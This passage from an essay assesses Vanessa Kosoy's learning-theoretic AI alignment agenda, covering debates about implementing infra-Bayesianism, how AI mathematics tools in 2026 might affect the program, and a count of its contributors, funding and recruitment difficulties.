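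This would make the search more promising, since it would mean that the world has enough structure for a frugal prior to exist. But researchers still wouldn't know what the prior is, and they need to know that to prove alignment. Success at predicting text is also no evidence for the third property, which concerns planning.

One could try to extract the prior by studying why networks generalize as they do. Kosoy includes this among her research directions but gives it low priority, because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough might help people build more capable AIs before anybody can align them. She would leave it to researchers who are especially well placed to do it and have the discipline to keep dangerous results to themselves. A reviewer of her 2023 statement saw more promise in it, and suggested that ideas from singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to the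 same question, could be useful to the agenda, and vice versa.

In a 2025 discussion that included the alignment researcher Abram Demski, about what infra-Bayesianism could contribute to real systems, one commenter argued that any version able to compete with language models would amount to a change in how companies fine-tune those models, or in the software around them, to make them generalize more cautiously. In the commenter's view, few of the theorems would carry over, leaving a general pessimism in the face of uncertainty. The commenter also doubted that results for worlds without traps are relevant to making such a system safe.

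Kosoy replied that she doesn't usually regard a safer language-model agent as a viable route to alignment, and that PSI is her best guess. The commenter agreed that the language-model route probably fails, but didn't expect transparent Bayesian methods to soon match huge opaque models at tasks like predicting text.

Demski told the commenter that this showed a lack of imagination. Developers currently reward a model's whole chain of reasoning according to its outcome, which resembles model-free reinforcement learning, where reward shapes behavior directly. He suggested a design closer to model-based reinforcement learning, in which one part learns how the world works and another uses that knowledge to plan. Such a system could stay close to existing neural networks and be easier to inspect. He called the idea very speculative. The commenter agreed that the design was possible in principle,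 but thought it would be very hard for it to catch up with existing systems, and that a system that no longer predicted text might be less transparent.

Demski's suggestion matters for PSI whether or not it is infra-Bayesian, because Kosoy's case for inner alignment is easier to make if an AI uses separate processes to learn hypotheses and to plan with them. But separating the two doesn't make the learned part a frugal prior with known properties. Demski compared a language model before fine-tuning to the result of updating a prior over circuits (small networks of simple operations) on training data. He added that the winning circuits also do some learning, and that the assumptions behind that learning are harder to describe. If he is right, there are two priors to describe, and the one within the circuits appears only after training.

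Kosoy declined to speculate in public about rough implementations of infra-Bayesianism because she thought the information could be dangerous. The commenter found this fair but said the conversation then couldn't make meaningful progress. Her caution is reasonable if such an implementation would make AIs more capable, and it is consistent with her reluctance to promote deep learning research. But one of the main doubts about the approach is whether it can be competitive, and outsiders can't tell whether she is withholding a good answer or doesn't have one. Other people can still build and test such systems, as Aryal and colleagues did with their small infra-Bayesian agent, though their results don't show what Kosoy has in mind.

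### The hope for 2028

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* ends its call for more researchers with "See you all in 2028", and Kosoy's footnote to the line reads "I hope...". The line isn't a forecast that the program will be finished by then. In the 2025 discussion, she thought it unlikely that any method could noticeably reduce the danger within two years, but more likely than not that humanity has over fifteen years, which would leave until about 2040. The remaining steps would be hard to complete even by then, let alone by 2028.

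Meanwhile, AI systems have advanced very quickly in mathematics, the program's subject. In February 2026, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) counted a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad among recent advances and addressed the move from competition problems to professional research. The same month, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their AI models (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

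By August, OpenAI had claimed that an internal version of its Astra model solved ten problems on which the main result hadn't improved for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, notes that the company put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem and published the results in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. He also points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success.

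Kosoy gave her estimate of fifteen years before these results. Skill at mathematics doesn't measure how soon an AI could become dangerous, but the results make it harder to be confident that the abilities an AI would need to threaten humanity are as far off as her estimate implies.

### Whether AI mathematicians could speed up the program

The same progress might shorten the program. *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (Kearns and Roth, 2026) reports that AI tools can now develop and write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. Kearns and Roth work on the theory of machine learning, the field closest to the agenda. Kosoy had a similar experience in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra worked from her and Pathak's notes to improve the regret bound for their bandit algorithm. The agenda also has many open problems that people could hand to such systems in parallel.

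Others are more cautious. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, divides most of the recent results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026), in *LLMs in math 2026*, thinks AI models began in 2026 to improve his understanding of mathematics on balance, but that the effect is still relatively small. Their most straightforward use for him is writing code to compute examples.

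Both kinds of result that Schneier describes would be useful to Kosoy. A counterexample refuted her conjecture that an ideal agent's policy nearly determines its goal, and an AI might have found one sooner. Known techniques could also do much to improve the regret bounds for string machines or polytope-MDPs. But an AI can look for a proof or a counterexample only after somebody has stated the problem precisely. Nobody has yet done this for the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, the notion of a user, or the frugal prior, where the task is to find the right language for stating the problem. Systems that only prove theorems would therefore help most with the parts of the program that are already the most advanced.

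AI companies are also interested in these systems. Quanta Magazine reports that some mathematicians are leaving universities to work for them. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, attributes part of the companies' interest to a belief that general intelligence requires combining machine learning with the precision of mathematics. If that belief is correct, the tools that help Kosoy prove theorems will also help companies build the AIs she wants to be ready for. Faster proofs would then give her program more time only if they helped it more than they helped the companies.

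## Who works on the agenda

The agenda has so far depended on a handful of people, though AI systems may eventually do much of its mathematics. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, calls the agenda "our last best chance for solving the technical alignment problem" and argues that even successful regulation would only give research like this more time.

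### Counting from public records

The largest public record is the topic page *Infra-Bayesianism*, where users of the forum LessWrong collect articles on the theory. It lists 69 articles from August 2020 to December 2025, naming a single author for 60 of them and no authors for the other nine, which are joint works. The list includes some articles that barely concern the theory, such as an essay on the history of rationalism before LessWrong, and omits Cataltepe and Kosoy's article on string machines. The count below leaves out the barely related articles and adds the one on string machines and the technical papers published since 2024.

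A sustained contributor has at least three works on the theory, with at least six months between the first and the last. Proofs posted separately from the main article don't count as extra works. Contributors who don't meet this standard form a second group. Most of them did a single project, often on a fellowship.

A third group applied or tested the ideas without Kosoy. It includes Paul Rapoport, who supervised the 2026 experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent, and the LessWrong user Lorxus, who wrote a new explanation of the theory and entered the ALTER prize. The last group is outsiders who only discuss or cite the work, and the table gives two examples.

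| Group | Name | Work | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained | Kosoy | The agenda, physicalism, robust bandits, ambiguous online learning | 2018–2026 |
| Sustained | Appel | Infra-Bayesian theory; physicalism and robust decision making with Kosoy | 2020–2025 |
| Sustained | Gelb | Five introductory articles, including one on Newcomb's problem | 2025 |
| Single project | Matolcsi | Critical review and study of the guarantees | 2023 |
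| Single project | Szűcs | Quantum mechanics and physicalism | 2023–2024 |
| Single project | Gabor | Infra-Bayesian haggling | 2024 |
| Single project | Cataltepe | Running times of string machines, with Kosoy | 2024 |
| Single project | Ogren | Physicalism without monotonicity | 2025 |
| Single project | Pathak | Efficient learning for robust bandits, with Kosoy | 2026 |
| Independent use | Soto | Summary and critique of PreDCA | 2022 |
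| Independent use | Lorxus | New explanation of the theory, prize entry | 2023 |
| Independent use | Rapoport and 14 co-authors | Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent | 2026 |
| Discussion | Byrnes | Response to Kosoy's views on AI safety | 2021 |
| Discussion | Wyeth | Link between AIXI's mathematics and imprecise probability | 2025 |

The first two groups contain at least nine people. There may be more, because the nine joint articles may have other authors and some scholars' work, such as the draft on polytope-MDPs, remains unpublished. A more generous count would also include Viktoria Malyasova, who wrote articles on two subjects close to the agenda, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem about how opinions merge (2022) and population games (2023).

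At least two people, Kosoy and Pathak, are working on the agenda now, and Appel is probably a third. Kosoy and Pathak both give CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, as their affiliation on their 2026 paper, and Kosoy also gives the Technion. Appel published a paper with Kosoy in 2025, and *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated grant appeal by Kosoy, lists the two of them as CORAL's whole team.

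It is less clear whether the others will continue. Gelb's last article on the topic page is from December 2025. Matolcsi posted his four articles within two months in early 2023. The count includes nothing by Szűcs, Gabor or Cataltepe after 2024. Ogren helped Kosoy revise her 2023 statement of the agenda and later repaired the bridge transform. He is her spouse, as she mentions in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, so his work isn't much evidence that the agenda attracts strangers.

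Kosoy, Appel and Gelb wrote 28 of the 60 articles on the topic page that have a named author. The page has nine articles each from 2020 and 2021, twelve from 2022, eighteen from 2023, five from 2024 and sixteen from 2025. Gelb posted nine of the 2025 articles, four of which contain only proofs. Without her articles, the 2025 total would be seven, so much of the apparent recovery after 2024 is due to her.

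Yearly surveys of AI safety research also give rough estimates of how many people work on each agenda. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) is based on about an hour of work per entry and only public information. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is based on about two hours per entry and notes that its compilers were specialists in almost none of the subjects. A list of named works takes longer to compile, but anyone can check it.

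### Institutions and money

For most of its history, the agenda had no organization of its own. Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and sat on the executive board of ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience. MATS's *Agent Foundations* lists both roles and describes her as the mentor of a track in its training program. She met her scholars in a weekly one-hour group video call and gave them detailed comments on their drafts, and they could text her between calls. MATS also referred prospective applicants to Matolcsi's critical review so they could read the case against the theory before applying.

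This track brought in several of the single-project contributors. Szűcs's first article came from a MATS research sprint, and Kosoy later cited five projects by her MATS scholars as examples of what a newcomer could do in a few months. The ALTER prize was another attempt to attract people in 2023. Lorxus posted an entry on September 30, just before the deadline, but it is unclear whether ALTER awarded the prize.

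ARIA, the British government's research agency, provided some of the later funding through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million program to develop AI whose behavior people can verify mathematically. Kosoy, on behalf of ALTER, led "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", one of the 22 projects in the program's theory section. ARIA now lists her project and six others as closed. David Jaz Myers, who found the error in Kosoy's sketch of probabilistic string machines, leads one of the 15 that are still active.

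CORAL spent about $400,000 in the year before Kosoy wrote her funding appeal. The money came from ARIA, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy directly. She posted the appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, to fund a third researcher for about a year. It raised nothing and received no comments. Pathak's later affiliation with CORAL suggests that the group found a third researcher anyway. Donors can also give to the *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, a charity project in San Francisco that supports researchers on learning-theoretic alignment.

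In February 2025, Kosoy tried to set up a mentorship program of her own. She planned to accept two to four people, pay them a stipend from the end of May to the end of August, and bring them together for a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. Each would take a project from her list and write a fuller or more rigorous account of an existing idea. Outstanding participants would be the first candidates for any research positions she could create. Kosoy later reported that interest had been "modest", and then cancelled the program for lack of funding.

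She suggested that people who wanted her as a mentor apply instead to PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from many fields into AI safety. She mentored in its 2026 summer fellowship, and said that exceptional fellows might get a further paid fellowship at CORAL if there was money. The count includes no work from that summer, though it may be too early to expect any. Through PIBBSS she can reach applicants without raising money for a whole program, but few of them are likely to be learning theorists. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* invites people from neuroscience, evolutionary biology, dynamical systems and philosophy, among other fields.

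### Uptake outside the circle

The best sign of outside interest is the 2026 paper by Aryal and colleagues on their infra-Bayesian agent. It has fifteen authors, more than the nine people known to have contributed to the theory. Fourteen of the fifteen took part in a project that Rapoport, of the University of Chicago, supervised for SPAR, a mentorship program in AI safety. Kosoy is not an author. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted the paper.

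The project shows that people in a mentored group can learn enough of the theory to turn it into working code. But Aryal and colleagues came to the theory through an AI safety program, so their work isn't evidence that researchers in other fields have taken it up. They cite Kosoy, Appel and Gelb when summarizing earlier theoretical work on infra-Bayesianism, the same three people who qualify as sustained contributors. They also note that comparatively little work had turned the theory into concrete agents.

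Learning theorists outside alignment have studied similar problems. The closest work that Kosoy and Pathak mention is by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David. In their framework, each hypothesis permits a set of labels for each case, and the learner has to guess one of the labels that the true hypothesis permits. As in a robust bandit, the learner competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. In Kosoy's ambiguous online learning, the learner has to predict a set of labels instead of just one.

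Another example is online learning against a "smoothed" adversary, which may not make any outcome more than, say, ten times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. The distributions that meet this condition form a credal set, so the smoothed adversary is a special case of the adversary in a robust bandit. Researchers have shown that the restriction makes efficient learning possible, given a subroutine that finds the best hypothesis for any data. However, their learner knows the credal set from the start, whereas a robust bandit learner must discover it. Their learner also competes with the best hypothesis in hindsight, which is a harder standard than the guaranteed value that a robust bandit learner must match.

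These similarities support Kosoy's view that her problems belong to learning theory and that ordinary methods can make progress on them, but they don't show that learning theorists use her results. In their survey of related work, Kosoy and Pathak mention nobody outside the agenda who has extended the theory of robust bandits, though they would have had good reason to cite such a paper. But Kosoy introduced these bandits only in 2024, and two years is not long for a new definition to spread in mathematics.

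Cole Wyeth, a co-author of the 2025 work on the grain-of-truth problem, came to related ideas from AIXI. The title of one of his articles on the topic page is a joke about having "invented" a theory of semimeasures and ending up with imprecise probability. Semimeasures are like probability distributions but may add up to less than 1. If researchers who start elsewhere keep arriving at sets of probability distributions, that is some evidence that the concept is useful. It is weaker evidence for the agenda as a whole, because imprecise probability is much older than infra-Bayesianism.

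On LessWrong, many more people seem to follow the agenda than contribute to it. On the topic page, a 2022 series of introductory videos has a vote score of 140, and Kosoy's 2023 statement of the agenda has 144. The article on linear bandits has 40, Szűcs's on quantum mechanics 34, and Gabor's on haggling 30. Votes are a crude measure, since approving of a video takes less effort than checking a proof, but they suggest that the program does not lack interested readers.

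### Why there are so few

The mathematics required excludes most people in AI safety. MATS wanted scholars who had proved difficult original theorems, could turn a vague idea into a precise problem, and knew the theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis. For the 2025 program, Kosoy expected doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science, preferably with a publication, and planned to give them a test. These requirements are reasonable for work that consists largely of proving theorems. They explain the shortage of alignment researchers working on the agenda better than the shortage of mathematicians, because universities all over the world train people who meet them.

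The 2020 introductory articles are long and technical, which may have put off some of those mathematicians. Appel later wrote that he could explain many of the ideas better from scratch. He began an online textbook with exercises, but found it hard to get feedback because someone had to work through all the exercises. The topic page lists the first part of the exercises, from September 2022, but no second part. Earlier that year, the page also carried a job advertisement for someone to help communicate the theory.

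Many more introductions have appeared since then. The topic page lists at least ten attempts to explain infra-Bayesianism after the original articles, from summaries and videos to Gelb's five articles of 2025. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered $500 for an explanation in game-theoretic terms. Less new research has followed than one would expect if poor explanations had been the main obstacle, but most of these introductions cover infra-Bayesianism and not the rest of the agenda. A newcomer who wants to work on metacognitive agents or string machines has much less to read, which may be why Kosoy's 2025 projects were mostly about writing up such ideas properly.

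Lack of money had a more direct effect. Kosoy's mentorship program had at most four places, so even modest interest might have filled it, but she couldn't pay for it. The failed appeal on Manifund and the end of the ARIA project also suggest that lack of money limited the work. Still, more money might not have been enough. Kosoy listed likely reasons that her plan to hire a third researcher could fail. The first was that CORAL might not find a suitable person, and the second was that the person might not be skilled enough.

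Doubt about the approach probably also matters, though it is hard to separate from the lack of money because donors don't fund approaches they doubt. Matolcsi studied the theory closely and was critical of it. Byrnes questioned whether its model of agents fits future AI. Many people also expect dangerous AI sooner than Kosoy does, and a mathematician who expects it within a few years has little reason to start on a theory that may take much longer. People who want to work on AI safety also have other attractive options. According to *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship*, past fellows have gone on to Anthropic, Google, Oxford, and the British government's AI Security Institute.

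When Kosoy asked people why they hadn't applied to her 2025 program, hardly anyone answered. One person had put off deciding until after an online course in learning theory that seemed to be connected to the program. Pathak had already asked to see the list of projects before spending time on an application, and Kosoy added some examples to her announcement. Neither person expressed doubt about the theory. But people who think an agenda is hopeless are unlikely to read an invitation to join it, let alone explain why they declined.

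Another possible reason for the silence, according to one LessWrong commenter, is that very few people can evaluate Kosoy's claims. The commenter thought that those who did discuss infra-Bayesianism seemed reasonably impressed. If few people can evaluate the work, the group working on it may stay small, because donors and students look to experts they trust, and the theory has hardly any experts apart from its creators.

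### Whether more researchers would help

Even with enough money and applicants, a larger group might not progress much faster. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a research program doesn't help much. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy replies that this is not at all true of her program, because it has many well-prepared problems that people can work on in parallel. She planned to put considerable effort into recruiting, hoping to accelerate progress "by a significant factor".

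The individual projects partly support Kosoy. Szűcs could study quantum mechanics, Gabor bargaining between agents, and Cataltepe the running times of string machines without waiting for one another's results. For the 2025 program, Kosoy listed nine examples of possible topics, including metacognitive agents, string machines, and new versions of the bridge transform. These topics are different enough that nine people could start on them at once. Pathak's work with Kosoy is an even better example, because they solved a special case of a problem that Kosoy's earlier papers had left open.

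But much of this work also depends on Kosoy. She co-authored the papers by Cataltepe, Pathak and Appel that appeared from 2024 onward, and Ogren credits her with the mathematics in his article. In the 2025 program, she would have done most of the mentoring herself, with weekly video calls for each participant. At four people a year, she could train twenty in five years, and if they were like the earlier scholars, most would leave after one project. Even researchers working on different problems at the same time may have to wait for her attention.

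A program can avoid this if newcomers learn from one another. Gelb's introductions and Rapoport's project are steps in that direction, since neither requires Kosoy to teach each reader or participant. Appel, who knows the theory as well as anyone, could presumably supervise people too. Soares doubts whether additional researchers would then pursue Kosoy's program rather than drift toward their own. There are too few cases to settle this, but several people who published on the theory have no later work on it in the count.

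The problems that newcomers can take up in parallel also leave out a large part of the agenda. Kosoy lists CORAL's main areas as compositional learning theory, metacognitive agents and multi-agent situations. All three belong to the theory of agents, and her appeal mentions PSI only as one candidate for an alignment protocol. PSI was not among the nine topics for the 2025 program either. This fits her four-step plan, which puts the theory first, and it leaves Kosoy as the only one of the nine contributors who has published work on PSI's design.

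The small number of people working on the agenda limits how confident anyone can be in results that few have checked, though it isn't evidence against the theorems. Outside readers have already found an important error in the sketch of probabilistic string machines and a counterexample to a conjecture about goals. Both concerned tentative ideas, but they suggest that more readers would find more mistakes. Checking matters more now that AI models draft some of the proofs.

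Slow progress is also weaker evidence against the agenda because so few people work on it. In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* called the rate of progress "pretty good" for the hours invested, though most of the work still lay ahead. If hundreds of mathematicians had spent years on PSI without defining a user precisely, this would be strong evidence that the definition is very hard to find or doesn't exist. Hardly anyone except Kosoy has tried, so the missing definition is much weaker evidence. For the same reason, the fact that nobody has yet found a fatal flaw in the protocol is little evidence that it has none.
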